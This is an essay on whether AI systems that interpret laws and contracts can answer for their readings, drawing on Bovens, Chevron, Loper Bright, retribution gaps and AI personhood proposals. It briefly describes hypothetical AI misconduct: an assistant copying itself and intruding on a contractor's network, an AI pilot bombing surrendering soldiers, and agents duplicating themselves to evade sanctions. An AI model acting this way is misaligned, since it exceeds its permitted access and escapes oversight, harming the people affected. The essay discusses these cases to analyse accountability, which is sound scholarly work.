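# Whether an AI Interpreter Can Be Held Accountable, or Only the People Behind It

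## What accountability is and why it was a reason to defer

Laws, contracts and instructions are often unclear, and somebody has to decide what they mean before anyone can act on them. That work increasingly starts with an AI system. An AI interpreter is an AI system whose reading of a law, contract or instruction people rely on to make decisions. Lawyers, philosophers and scholars of government disagree about who can answer for such a reading. Some think the system itself could one day do so, some think only the people behind it can, and some think that in certain cases nobody can. The dispute matters in practice because courts have sometimes deferred to readings they would not have reached themselves, partly because somebody answered to the public for those readings.

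AI systems interpret legal texts and other rules in several settings. Judges and their clerks can ask a chatbot what an ordinary word means or how earlier courts construed a clause. Agencies can use models to draft decisions under their own rules, and companies can use them to check what a contract's termination clause requires. Chatbots also operate under long written rules from their developers, so when a user asks for something those rules do not plainly cover, the chatbot's answer reflects an interpretation of them.

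In an invented case, a US federal agency pays a monthly supplement to disabled adults who "live alone", a phrase the statute leaves undefined. Mrs Hale claims the supplement. Her son works shifts nearby and sleeps in her spare room three nights a week, though he rents a flat in another town. She lives alone if the phrase means that nobody else has a home at her address, but not on a stricter reading that also rules out another adult regularly sleeping there. The agency has licensed an AI system from a software company. A caseworker enters the file, and the system returns a draft refusal based on the stricter reading, with two paragraphs of reasons. The caseworker signs it, and Mrs Hale loses the supplement.

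Both readings are defensible. The strict one saves money and is easier to check, while the generous one lets people who have no help at home on most nights keep the supplement. Mrs Hale appeals and wants to know who will answer for the choice. It could be the system, the caseworker, the head of the agency, the software company or the politicians above them.

### What it takes to hold someone to account

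In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens, a professor of public administration, traced the word "accountability" to bookkeeping. In 1085 William I ordered the property holders of England to render a count of what they possessed, and royal agents listed the results in the Domesday Books. Citizens now expect their governments to account to them, as subjects once did to kings. The word has gained such positive associations that people use it to mean openness, fairness, efficiency and even courtesy in office. Bovens complained that such broad usage makes it very hard to establish whether a given official is accountable.

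He responded by defining accountability narrowly, as "a relationship between an actor and a forum". The actor, a person or an organisation, has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist.

Account-giving of this kind moves from explanation to questioning to judgement, with consequences if the judgement is unfavourable. In Mrs Hale's case, the agency would first tell an appeal tribunal what it did and why it read "live alone" strictly. The tribunal would then ask whether anyone had considered the son's own flat, and whether the agency had read the phrase the same way for other claimants. Finally, it would reach a judgement, and if that went against the agency, the result might be a reversal, a public reprimand or pressure to reopen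 similar files.

Scholars have disagreed about whether accountability requires consequences or only reporting, justification and debate. Bovens sided with those who require possible sanctions, even if the forum never uses them, because without them the actor is only handing over information. He preferred the word "consequences" to "sanctions", partly because an ombudsman with no power to fine can still be very good at getting people redress. The consequences he lists include fines, disciplinary measures, a minister's forced resignation, a ruined public image, and a veto with which the forum blocks or amends the actor's decision. A tribunal that reverses the refusal has changed the decision, but whether it has done anything to the decision-maker depends on who, or what, the decision-maker is.

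Transparency, consultation and control are often mistaken for accountability, but they fall outside the definition. If the agency published the AI system's instructions and error rates, that would be transparency, which gives a forum information but does not create the forum. If it had asked disability groups about the phrase before the system went live, that would be consultation, whereas an actor gives account after the fact. Control is the power to reconfigure the system or switch it off. Bovens treated accountability as one form of control among several, since orders and budgets also direct conduct without requiring anyone to justify anything. The difference is easy to miss with machines, because a developer can have nearly complete control over a model even if no forum has ever asked anyone to defend what the model produced.

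People also use "accountability" interchangeably with moral responsibility, legal liability and legitimacy. Some languages make this more likely. Bovens noted that French, German and Japanese, among others, had no exact equivalent that separated "accountability" from "responsibility".

Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame or praise, and on most accounts it requires some knowledge of what one was doing and some control over it. The caseworker who signed Mrs Hale's letter at the end of a day with sixty files may deserve very little blame, yet her supervisor can still call her in to explain why she signed. Conversely, an official who knew that the system misread the rule and kept quiet deserves a good deal of blame, but may retire before any forum questions them.

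Legal liability is what the law makes someone pay or suffer. An accounting in court often ends in liability, but liability can arise without fault, and an insurer can pay it. If the software company paid Mrs Hale a settlement under a confidentiality clause, it would resolve its liability without explaining anything to anyone.

Legitimacy is about whether someone has the right to decide, and whether people have reason to accept a decision they dislike. Accountability is one source of legitimacy. Fair procedure and lawful appointment are others, so a judge with life tenure can decide legitimately without answering to voters.

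### Answering for someone else

Mrs Hale's list of candidates is long because many people contribute to decisions in large organisations. Bovens called this the problem of many hands and described how forums cope with it. A court will often treat the whole organisation as the actor rather than look for the individual responsible. A medical tribunal instead tries to establish exactly what one doctor did. Parliaments mostly hold the minister publicly responsible for what the staff did, and the minister then raises it with the staff in private.

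When a superior answers for a subordinate in this way, the subordinate's accountability to the outside world is derivative. Likewise, an AI's accountability is derivative when a principal (a person or body on whose behalf the AI acts, such as its developer, the agency that deploys it or a public official) explains what the AI did, faces judgement for it and bears the consequences. Under direct accountability, the AI would have to do all of that itself.

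Parliamentary democracies rely on derivative accountability. Voters delegate power to representatives, who delegate most of it to ministers, who delegate much of theirs to civil servants, and each group answers to the one that delegated power to it. Everyone in the middle is both an actor, who gives an account, and a forum, which receives one. Bovens observed that only the voters and the front-line civil servants, at the two ends of the chain, never change roles. Mrs Hale's caseworker will not answer to voters directly, and nobody considers that a failure of the system.

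### Two reasons to defer to an agency

Deference means accepting another's reading of a text because of who gave it, even where one would have read the text differently. A judge who studies an agency's reasons and agrees with them has not deferred, because she accepts the reading on its merits. For forty years, American federal courts deferred to agencies in this sense under the test from the Supreme Court's decision in *Chevron U. S. A. Inc. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (1984).

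The case was about the meaning of "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act. States that had missed national air-quality standards had to require permits for new or modified stationary sources of pollution, and the term could mean either each piece of polluting equipment or the whole plant. If it means the whole plant, an operator can replace one unit without meeting the permit conditions so long as the site's total emissions do not rise, as if the plant were under a single bubble. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ruled out this "bubble" approach for these states in 1980, then allowed it after a new administration took office in 1981. Environmental groups challenged the change, and an appeals court set the new rule aside. All six justices who decided the case voted to restore it.

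Their test had two steps. A court first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the question, and if Congress had, the agency's view made no difference. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any permissible answer from the agency, even if it would have chosen another. Later decisions largely confined the test to formal products such as regulations issued after public notice and comment, so a refusal letter to one claimant would probably not have received deference under it. If the benefits agency had instead issued the strict reading of "live alone" as a regulation, a court applying the test would very likely have found the reading permissible and accepted it, leaving aside whether it should matter that a machine drafted the regulation.

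The justices based this deference on expertise and political accountability. The regulatory scheme was technical and complex, and judges are not experts in the field. Choosing between the unit and the plant also meant weighing clean air against economic growth, and Congress had not done that in enough detail to settle the case. The Supreme Court thought judges should not make that choice because they have no constituency, but that an agency could properly rely on the current administration's views of wise policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024), a briefing for Congress, lists both reasons, along with the assumption that Congress delegates the power to interpret a statute when it leaves the statute ambiguous.

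Expertise and accountability support deference in different ways. Expertise is evidence that an answer is right. Accountability is no evidence of that at all. It is a reason to let a particular official choose where several answers are defensible, because the people who have to live with the choice can do something about whoever made it. The EPA's turnabout brings this out. Its engineers presumably knew as much about smokestacks in 1980 as they did a year later, and what had changed was the President. (The example is less tidy than it looks, since the justices put the 1980 position down mainly to earlier appeals court rulings.)

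The Court also acknowledged that this accountability was indirect, writing, "While agencies are not directly accountable to the people, the Chief Executive is." Nobody votes for the head of the EPA or the staff who drafted the bubble rule. The staff answered to their superiors, the superiors to the President, and the President to the electorate. An agency therefore earned a court's deference partly because the President was accountable to voters.

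That arrangement depends on each superior having some hold over the people below. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court treated the power to dismiss as the test of that hold. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports that the justices ruled, six to three, that Congress may not limit the President to removing members of the Federal Trade Commission "for cause", and overruled a 1935 precedent that had allowed such limits. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote, as quoted by Ballotpedia, that only subordinates whom the President can remove remain "accountable to the President, and the President to the people".

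One can reject the constitutional conclusion and still find the reasoning behind it forceful. The reasoning applies Bovens's point about consequences one level down, to a superior who can do nothing to a subordinate and so is poorly placed to answer for that subordinate's conduct. But a 2012 report from a federal advisory agency had described removal protections as securing independence from political interference, which one might well want from experts. Accountability and expertise, the two grounds for deference, can therefore conflict.

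### What Loper Bright changed and what it left

On June 28, 2024, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a challenge to a federal fisheries rule. Roberts, writing for the majority, relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs how courts review federal agencies. The Act requires the reviewing court to decide "all relevant questions of law". The majority concluded that judges must therefore exercise independent judgement and may not defer to an agency merely because a statute is ambiguous.

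The majority argued mainly against the idea that Congress delegates power to an agency whenever it writes an ambiguous statute. Congress may leave a phrase unclear because it never thought of the problem or because it could not agree. Judges often interpret unclear statutes in cases that involve no agency, and they look for the best reading without assuming that anyone was given the power to choose one. The majority saw no reason to do otherwise when an agency is a party, and on its view a merely "permissible" reading is not enough.

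The majority also answered the two older grounds for deference, expertise and accountability. On expertise, it held that courts, not agencies, have special competence in resolving statutory ambiguities. Where a question is technical, the agency can present its knowledge to the judge, who will weigh it with everything else. On accountability, the majority accepted that Congress presumably wants political actors to make policy, but denied that interpreting an unclear statute is policymaking.

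Justice Elena Kagan's dissent gave examples of questions that legal tools may not settle, such as when a polymer of amino acids counts as a "protein", how different a squirrel population must be from others to be "distinct", and how much aircraft noise is consistent with restoring the "natural quiet" of the Grand Canyon. She agreed that courts should use every legal tool they have on such phrases. But when those tools run out, she argued, the answer depends on scientific knowledge, long experience of the programme or a choice between competing goods. Agencies have the knowledge and experience, and they report to a President who answers to the public for policy. She wrote that courts have "no such accountability".

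The main question is whether a statute still has a single best meaning to find after a judge has used all the legal tools. The majority would have Mrs Hale's judge keep studying the context of "live alone" and the structure of the statute until one reading proves better than the others. Kagan would expect the judge to reach a point where the only thing left to decide is whether the supplement should be cheaper or more generous. She seems to have the stronger argument about the canyon, because it is hard to believe that Congress fixed a number of flights when it wrote "natural quiet". But the majority fairly objects that, under Chevron, courts gave agencies the benefit of the doubt on every sort of ambiguity, including ones that had little to do with the agencies' technical knowledge.

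The majority left some existing practices in place, which narrows part of the disagreement. One is that courts give respect to an agency's reading when it is persuasive, which goes back to the Supreme Court's *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944). Seven employees of a packing plant in Fort Worth had agreed to spend several nights a week in or near the company's fire hall. They could sleep or play pool as long as they answered alarms, and they sued for overtime. The federal Administrator who enforced the wage law had published guidance on such waiting time. He thought the men's sleeping and eating hours should not count as work and the remaining hours should.

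The justices held that his view did not bind the courts but that judges could properly turn to it for guidance. Its weight would depend on how thoroughly he had considered the matter, whether his reasoning was valid, whether he had been consistent, and anything else that gave it "power to persuade, if lacking power to control". They mentioned that he acted in the course of official duty and had specialised experience and wider investigations to draw on, but none of the factors they named concerns who could dismiss him. In June 2026, writing about how lower courts have applied Loper Bright, the Center for Progressive Reform called this power to persuade relatively limited.

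McGinnis and Pillari (2026) would limit deference further. They argue that a court may learn from an agency but should give its reading only as much weight as its persuasiveness warrants, treating agency expertise as "a source of illumination, not authority". The Chevron Court treated the President's influence over agencies as a reason to defer, but McGinnis and Pillari think that recognition of this political control, along with wider access to technical knowledge, has eroded the case for deference. They are right if expertise is all an agency offers, because a reading that changes with the President is weak evidence of what a statute means. But if the agency is offering a policy choice for which someone will be held accountable, a change after an election is roughly what we should expect.

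Statutes can also still give agencies discretion. Some authorise an agency to define a particular term by regulation, and others use words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable" that leave it room. The Supreme Court held that when the best reading of a statute is that it delegates discretion, the judge must recognise the delegation, fix its boundaries and make sure that the agency reasoned properly within them. The agency still makes the choice within those boundaries. The Congressional Research Service thought that courts might now find such delegations more readily, which would reduce the effect of the change.

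Much of Mrs Hale's case depends on how Congress worded the statute. If Congress had given the supplement to adults who live alone "as the agency shall define by regulation", the agency could have adopted the strict reading in a regulation. A judge who preferred the generous reading would probably have had to let the regulation stand, because Congress would have given the choice to officials who answer, through their superiors, to the voters. Without those words, the judge interprets "live alone" independently, and the two paragraphs of reasons in the refusal letter matter only as far as they persuade the judge.

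## The view that an AI cannot answer for its readings

The tribunal hearing Mrs Hale's appeal can summon the caseworker or the head of the agency, but it has no obvious way to summon the system that picked the strict reading of "live alone". Many philosophers and lawyers think trying would make no sense, because an AI can produce a reading, even a good one, but only people can answer for it. Bovens's sequence of explanation, questioning, judgement and consequences is a good test of this view, because an AI has more trouble with the later stages than the earlier ones.

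### Explaining, questioning and judging

Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that an AI system does not explain or even claim anything when it produces reasons. On their view, the two paragraphs of reasons in the refusal letter are not an explanation, and neither are the ten more the system could produce in seconds. This objection applies even if the reasons match what produced the answer.

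Sparrow and Flenady rely on the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom asserting something is an action that commits the speaker to defending the claim, accepting what follows from it and acting accordingly. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but makes no move to leave does not grasp what the words commit anyone to. A parrot that has learned to squawk "that is red" at red things is useful in the way a measuring instrument is. We can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, but the parrot has made no claim it might have to defend. Sparrow and Flenady put the outputs of AI in the same class. On their view, the draft refusal gives nobody a reason to believe anything until a person vouches for it.

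Sparrow and Flenady argue that machines cannot assert anything because they cannot be responsible. This explains rather well why "the computer said so" sounds like an excuse when a caseworker offers it. However, the argument would be circular as a proof that an AI cannot be accountable, because it assumes that machines cannot be responsible. One of their illustrations is also partly out of date. They noted that ChatGPT could report facts about the colour red but could not stop at a red light, whereas AI agents now routinely act on their own outputs. It is still hard to see what holding the software responsible for running the light would involve.

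At the questioning stage, the tribunal could ask the system whether the son's flat made a difference. But the model run that drafted the refusal ended when the draft was finished. A new run would build a defence from the file, much as a newly hired lawyer would, and the software company may have changed the model in the meantime. The Nation (2026), in a hostile feature on AI in the courts, complained that the owners of closed systems can alter them in secret and that nobody can challenge their reasoning on appeal. Those are faults in how companies currently sell the systems. If the agency had insisted on a frozen copy and a full log, the tribunal could rerun the same version on the file a hundred times, changing one fact each time, which nobody can do with a caseworker.

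Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, cite psychological research suggesting that humans, too, often do not know why they acted and make up reasons when asked. They imagine a clinician who misses a diagnosis and cannot say why, even looking back, yet everyone still regards her as responsible. They attribute this to her vulnerability, because her reputation, income and professional standing are at risk along with the patient's health. If the patient had instead uploaded lab results to an autonomous system and received the wrong diagnosis, the system would have had nothing at risk.

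Vulnerability matters even more when the forum reaches its judgement. Reversing the strict reading corrects the decision, but a judgement on an actor needs somebody to take it in. Vallor and Vierkant think we hold people responsible largely to make them more responsible in future. They regard responsible agency as a skill that people maintain through practice and other people's reactions. The caseworker who hears the ruling may wince and read the next file more carefully, but the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine its outputs, change only when an engineer changes them.

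An engineer could use the ruling to retrain the model, and the next letter might be better. Vallor and Vierkant would credit that improvement to the people who understood the ruling rather than to the model. A claimant who only wants the right supplement may not care about this distinction, but it matters to one who wants somebody to answer for the refusal.

### What a sanction would do

Punishment serves several purposes, and some apply to an AI much better than others. Deterrence works when an actor foresees a penalty, wants to avoid it and changes its behavior. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, asks what a penalty on an AI would apply to. If it applied to one instance, a single running copy in a single conversation, the user could open a new chat and carry on. If it applied to the whole model, it would also punish "innocent" instances.

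Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, make a similar point about the difficulty of identifying which AI to sanction. They imagine an AI assistant that launches seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' models to speed up someone's home internet. Three months later the FBI calls, because the network has been piggybacking on a defence contractor's. Some of the agents no longer exist, and it is unclear how many actors there were. Sanctioning the wrong AI will not deter the one responsible. Mrs Hale's case involves only one system and one draft, yet the sanction could still be aimed at the run that ended, the version the agency licensed or the developer's whole family of models.

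Krook adds that AI agents feel no guilt, and likens them to psychopaths, whom he calls impossible to punish. That overstates the case for deterrence, since a driver without a conscience will still slow down for a speed camera. But deterrence requires an actor with something to lose, and the agency's drafting system has no salary, career or liberty. Arbel and colleagues think the law could give AI agents with goals something to lose. The nearest existing counterpart to deterrence is training, in which developers reward some outputs and penalise others. Training can change behaviour very effectively, but it does so by altering the system, whereas a threat leaves the actor unchanged and gives it a reason to hold back.

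Defenders of retribution hold that wrongdoers should suffer in proportion to the wrong because they deserve to. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), the legal scholar Danaher argued that the spread of robots would create a "retribution gap", in which many people want someone punished for a harm but nobody deserves the punishment they want. People look for a culprit when someone is harmed, and experiments suggest that they punish according to desert even if they say they favour deterrence. As robots do more, they will cause more harm, so people will want to blame the robots or their makers. But Danaher thought that retributive blame is fair only for those who intended a harm or were reckless or grossly negligent about it. Robots probably lack the necessary states of mind. Their makers often cannot foresee what a learning system will do, and in large teams any remaining blame is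 divided among many people.

Danaher thought this gap much harder to close than a gap in compensation, because the law can order compensation without proof of fault but cannot make somebody deserve to suffer. He considered treating a company's senior managers like military commanders who answer for their troops. He discussed the precedent of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whom an American military commission condemned to death after the Second World War for his soldiers' crimes, although communications had broken down and he was allegedly unaware of the crimes. Many people think the verdict was unjust.

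A strict retributivist may answer that there is no gap, since nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. Danaher conceded the point about desert, but he worried about what people would do if their wish to punish went unsatisfied. They might scapegoat a programmer, or lose faith in courts that keep finding nobody to blame. He also saw an opening for reformers who want criminal justice to focus on reducing harm instead of retribution.

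Perhaps people will blame the machine. Danaher gives the example of Basil Fawlty, who thrashes his broken-down car with a branch in the sitcom *Fawlty Towers*. Danaher thought this might satisfy the urge to punish, but only through a kind of self-deception, and that manufacturers might encourage it to avoid blame themselves.

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, compared how people assign responsibility to humans and AIs. Their 307 participants, from the United States, Japan and Germany, read about a general who sends an aircraft to attack a factory. The pilot, a human for some participants and an AI for others, instead bombs surrendering soldiers. On a seven-point scale, the AI's average score for moral responsibility was above the midpoint overall, though not clearly so in Japan, and well below the human pilot's. The general got more blame for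 sending the AI than for sending the human. Averaged across pilot and general, responsibility was about the same in both versions. People therefore seem to shift some blame from the pilot to the general when the pilot is an AI, while still holding the AI partly responsible. But participants rated responsibility rather than choosing punishments, so the experiment is weaker evidence about whether they wanted anyone to suffer.

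The retribution gap matters less for most legal interpretation than for war crimes. Nobody deserves retribution for a defensible reading of "live alone", or, by Danaher's standard, for an ordinary careless mistake. The gap would arise if, for example, an AI grossly misread a sentencing rule and somebody spent an extra five years in prison. One of Danaher's reasons for not blaming the machine itself has weakened since 2016. He doubted that AI would have anything like beliefs and intentions, partly because chess programs and face-recognition systems did not work that way. That is less clear for a system that can argue about the son's flat. Sparrow and Flenady would reply that we still could not tell whether such a system was suffering, and so could not know whether we had punished it.

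Incapacitation, which means stopping an offender from doing further harm, is much easier. The agency can cut off the system's access to its files the same day, and unless copies are running elsewhere, that will prevent further harm more reliably than most prisons do. But the system contributes nothing to the process, so in Bovens's terms this is control without account-giving. Similarly, no one thinks a dangerous lift has answered for anything when a building manager takes it out of service.

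Compensation does not require the AI to be accountable either. The system owns nothing, so Mrs Hale's back payments would have to come from the agency, the software company, an insurer or a public fund of the kind Danaher suggested, and they would be worth the same to her whichever of them paid.

### Removing a model, or voting it out

The Supreme Court treated the power to dismiss subordinates as what keeps them accountable to the President. That power works mainly on officials who are still in their jobs and want to keep them. It does not make an agency's software accountable in the same way, even though the agency could stop using the software without cause, notice or a hearing. Retiring a model is more like recalling a car with faulty brakes, which protects drivers and may teach the manufacturer a lesson but does not disgrace the car.

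Scale further weakens the comparison with dismissal. Dismissing a caseworker removes one person's habits from one office, but a single set of weights may serve thousands of offices, so that one bad reading reaches every claimant in the country. In *Keep humans on the bench*, Kralik (2026) raised this worry about the Los Angeles County Superior Court, where some judges were trying out Learned Hand, a program that drafts tentative rulings. Kralik, a retired judge of that court, asked whether anyone wants a programming error to permeate an entire trial court. He prefers judges who see a new situation differently from one another, because the law develops out of their disagreement.

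Scale also has an advantage he did not mention, because withdrawing a faulty model ends the error everywhere on the same day, whereas retraining several thousand caseworkers could take years. But an agency whose offices all depend on one model will be reluctant to withdraw it, and the replacement may have the same faults, particularly if the same developer trained it on much of the same text. Changing supplier may not help much. Learned Hand reportedly runs on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so two rival products could easily use the same model. A new caseworker may also pick up the office's bad habits, but she can at least take warning from what happened to her predecessor. Krook mentions a possible equivalent for AI agents, in which a platform would make them read about earlier agents' penalties before admitting them. That might improve their behaviour, but it would not settle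 whether they had anything to fear.

Voters did not choose the agency's model and cannot vote it out. That proves little by itself, because the caseworker answers to voters only through her superiors, and a new President can likewise appoint an agency head who cancels the software contract. But the caseworker knows when an election is coming, and she may respond by changing how she works, arguing with her manager or resigning.

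Voters could conceivably elect one of the models themselves, each with a published record of how it had interpreted disputed phrases. The winning model would have a mandate of sorts, but the developer, not the model, would worry about the next election as a politician does.

### Judges for life and silent juries

These arguments may seem to rule out human judges and juries as well. American federal judges hold office for life and never face the voters. Jurors do not give reasons for their verdicts, and no higher court can reverse an acquittal. If judges and juries have authority anyway, it seems unfair to deny it to an AI because nobody can vote it out or punish it.

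Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, turns the objection into a test that assesses an AI judge only by its output. A program competes against, say, ten average human performers, and a panel of experts rates the work without knowing who or what produced it. The panel rates legal opinions by how persuasive they are. Volokh would accept a program that does at least as well as the average human, though the United States would probably have to amend its constitutions before appointing one. He also expects AI judges to write reasoned opinions, which juries don't have to do.

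The usual reply is that judges are accountable in other ways, through appointment, appeal, impeachment, discipline, reputation and their oath. Some of these count for much more than others. Appointment by the President with the Senate's consent gives a judge legitimacy, but it comes before the judge has decided anything, and with a constitutional amendment the Senate could confirm a model too. Appeal does not distinguish judges from models either, because a higher court can reverse a model's reading as readily as a judge's.

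Impeachment and discipline rarely reach a judge's interpretations of the law. The Senate's acquittal of Justice Samuel Chase in 1805 helped establish that Congress does not remove judges for their rulings, and the judges it has removed since then were mostly guilty of things like taking bribes or lying under oath. Federal law likewise lets a chief judge dismiss a misconduct complaint that is directly about the merits of a decision. Kralik points out that judges in his state, California, must defend their opinions publicly and face both the appeal courts and a disciplinary commission. But California's trial judges also stand for election, so they are a poor example of judges with life tenure. An honest federal judge who reads a statute badly is almost as unlikely to face formal sanctions as an AI interpreter is.

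Reputation is a better answer. A judge signs her opinion, and lawyers and other judges may criticise it by name for decades. Sparrow and Flenady, again following Brandom, describe judge-made law as a practice in which a judge who departs from precedent owes later judges a justification, and they can disown the decision if it is poor. This is a forum of sorts, and unlike impeachment it deals with readings. But it works only on a judge who cares what the others think, just as the oath works only on someone who would be ashamed to break it. Kralik writes that most judges hold themselves to high ideals and that some expect to answer to God. Nobody can check this from outside, and some judges plainly do not care what their critics say. Still, it is reasonable to expect most people to have a conscience, and there is no comparable reason to expect one of the agency's software. Paar (2026) argues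 in *Justice Not Found* that sounding like a judge is not enough to be one, and a conscience that responds to other people's criticism is a good candidate for what is missing.

Juries are harder to defend on these grounds, because few people will ever know the jurors' names. Cobb County Courier's *AI is showing up in court cases* describes a verdict as a sign that jurors are willing to bear accountability for imposing a punishment, and unanimity as a way for twelve people to share the moral weight. But being willing to bear accountability is different from having to give an account, and no forum makes jurors do that, so they have authority with almost no accountability. I think this is tolerable mostly because each jury has so little power. It decides one case under a judge's instructions and then disbands, and its verdict binds no other jury. A model that reads "live alone" for thousands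 of offices has far more power than a jury.

The objection therefore refutes the claim that only an interpreter we can punish or vote out may have authority, but it does not make the AI accountable. Passing Volokh's test would be evidence of skill, and so a reason to defer to the AI as an expert. Mrs Hale would learn that the reading was probably respectable, but she would still have nobody to answer for it.

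### What an institution could supply

Much of what the agency's system lacks is missing only because nobody has set it up. No rule requires the software company to keep the version that drafted the refusal, or empowers the tribunal to question it. No public procedure determines when a faulty model must be withdrawn. Legislatures could create these rules and this procedure, and could require their own approval before an agency uses a model to interpret statutes. The law could also settle part of the problem of identity by declaring that a particular licensed version counts as one actor, much as it treats a company as one legal person.

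A statute cannot make the system care about the outcome, and deterrence, reputation and the oath all depend on an actor who does. Retribution also requires an actor who can suffer. Vallor and Vierkant limit their claim to today's systems, so even if they are right, future systems may have something at stake. Sparrow and Flenady argue that we can tell real remorse from pretence only through expressive faces and bodies, so no behaviour by a machine could establish that it felt remorse. They admit that this is controversial, and Vallor and Vierkant's narrower claim is easier to defend because it does not depend on a disputed theory of how we know other minds. Deterrence might also work on a system that retribution could not, since a system that pursued goals might change course to avoid losing something without being able to suffer from the loss.

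## The view that an AI could be made to answer

Customers sue companies, regulators fine them and courts dissolve them, even though companies feel no pain. People who think an AI interpreter could answer for its own readings often start from this fact, because it suggests that a forum can hold something to account without first settling whether it feels anything. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) develops this comparison in detail.

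### The comparison with companies

List, a philosopher who studies collective decisions, counts something as an agent if it represents how things are, has goals, and can act on both. Firms, courts and governments can meet these conditions, just as people can. He thinks their agency is real, not metaphorical, because economists and political scientists need it to explain what firms and governments do. He suggests viewing a company as an AI system that runs on people and procedures instead of chips.

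One might object that a company's decisions are only its members' decisions. List's answer draws on theorems about voting, which Mrs Hale's tribunal can illustrate. Suppose the tribunal has three members, and she wins only if the generous reading is right, her son's real home is his flat, and she appealed on time. Each member doubts a different point.

| | Generous reading is right | Son's home is his flat | Appeal was on time | Would allow the appeal |
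|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second member | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the tribunal's three members vote on the appeal as a whole, the appellant loses by three votes to none. If they vote point by point and follow the results, she wins. The tribunal then has a position that none of its members holds, and it would be odd to make any of them defend it as their own.

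List admits that he has no such theorem about AI, but he doesn't think he needs one. A tribunal's decision is made up of its members' votes, whereas the engineers who built the agency's system only caused it to work as it does. He compares designers to parents, whom nobody normally holds responsible for an adult child's conduct. The comparison favors developers because it leaves out that they, unlike parents, license what they make to government agencies and can retrain it quickly.

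List (2019) argued in an earlier chapter, *Group Responsibility*, that organised groups can bear responsibility over and above that of their members, which supports holding companies liable in civil and even criminal law. His later paper gives the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company. Yet nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster, because the law focused on individual guilt and did not treat the company itself as a responsible agent.

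List points out that wanting to hold someone responsible for a hurricane does not make the hurricane responsible. He sets three conditions for responsibility. The agent must be able to judge what is right or wrong and respond to that judgement, it must have the information to do so, and it must control its choice. Companies can meet the first condition through compliance departments and ethics committees. A company can then answer outsiders' reasons with reasons of its own, which the philosopher Philip Pettit calls being "conversable".

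In 2021 List thought that existing AI systems did not yet meet these conditions. Today's chatbots will discuss at length whether it is fair to count a son who sleeps over between shifts, and a good argument will often change their answer. If that is all being conversable requires, the agency's system largely qualifies. Sparrow and Flenady would deny that any of this output counts as giving reasons, but List could ask them why a letter from a company's legal department should count.

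The comparison is weaker for consequences. A fine on a company costs its shareholders money and may cost its managers their bonuses, and some of them will change how the company works to prevent a repeat. List considers the objection that a company responds to reasons only because its members do, and answers that the capacity matters, however the company comes to have it. That is a fair answer about explaining and questioning, but a fine affects a company through the people in it who mind the fine, and there are no people in the agency's system.

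List would have regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system itself is fit to be held responsible or a legal representative assumes its responsibility. Assets or insurance would back either arrangement. A published reply, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, objects that requiring a "moral" machine is too onerous when there are other ways to check an AI's quality. It adds that transferring liability fills a gap only where there is already an independent reason to hold the group responsible. The second objection seems right about blame but too strict about payment, because people often guarantee other people's debts, and a guarantor has to pay without having done anything that needs explaining.

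### Personhood one duty at a time

To owe damages in its own name, an AI would need to be a legal person, meaning something that can hold rights and duties. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues that personhood is a bundle of obligations that societies assign to solve problems, and that it is a mistake to ask whether an AI really is a person. The bundle includes what the person owes others and what others owe the person, which we call rights. These obligations can be assigned separately, as they are with property, where someone may have the right to use land but not to sell it. A legislature could therefore make an AI liable to sanctions without giving it a vote, or let it make contracts without deciding whether it is conscious.

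Leibo and colleagues take their main precedent from maritime law, which lets a claimant sue a ship because its owner may live abroad or hide behind shell companies. A court can seize the ship and sell it to pay the judgment. They imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies, so anyone it harms has nobody to sue. If the agent had a registered identity and money of its own, a court could take the money or cancel the registration.

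They considered requiring every agent to have a human or corporate owner or guardian, but rejected this as insufficient because owners die, hide or argue that they could not have foreseen what the agent did. Their proposal is persuasive for agents that really have no owner. It would help Mrs Hale less, since everyone knows where to find the agency.

An AI can also escape a sanction in ways that a ship cannot. It could copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as the directors of a failed company sometimes start a "phoenix" company to avoid the old one's liabilities. Leibo and colleagues describe two kinds of registry that might prevent this. One gives each agent a lasting identity, tied to a human operator where there is one, and a financial stake that it forfeits for violations. The other registers an agent only if it belongs to a network that includes a supervisor who agrees to monitor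 it. If that agent causes harm, its supervisor, its peers and later agents from the same lineage may also face consequences.

The registry based on lineage suits interpretation better. If one run of the agency's system reads "live alone" strictly, other runs of the same version probably will too, so a sanction on a single run would achieve nothing. A registry could also make a new version inherit its predecessor's record, just as a merged company takes on old debts.

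But Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, apply their scheme to agents and not to the large models underneath. They assume other rules already constrain the few companies that train those models. The scheme leaves out much of what matters for an interpreter, because the meaning a system gives to ordinary words like "alone" comes mostly from the underlying model.

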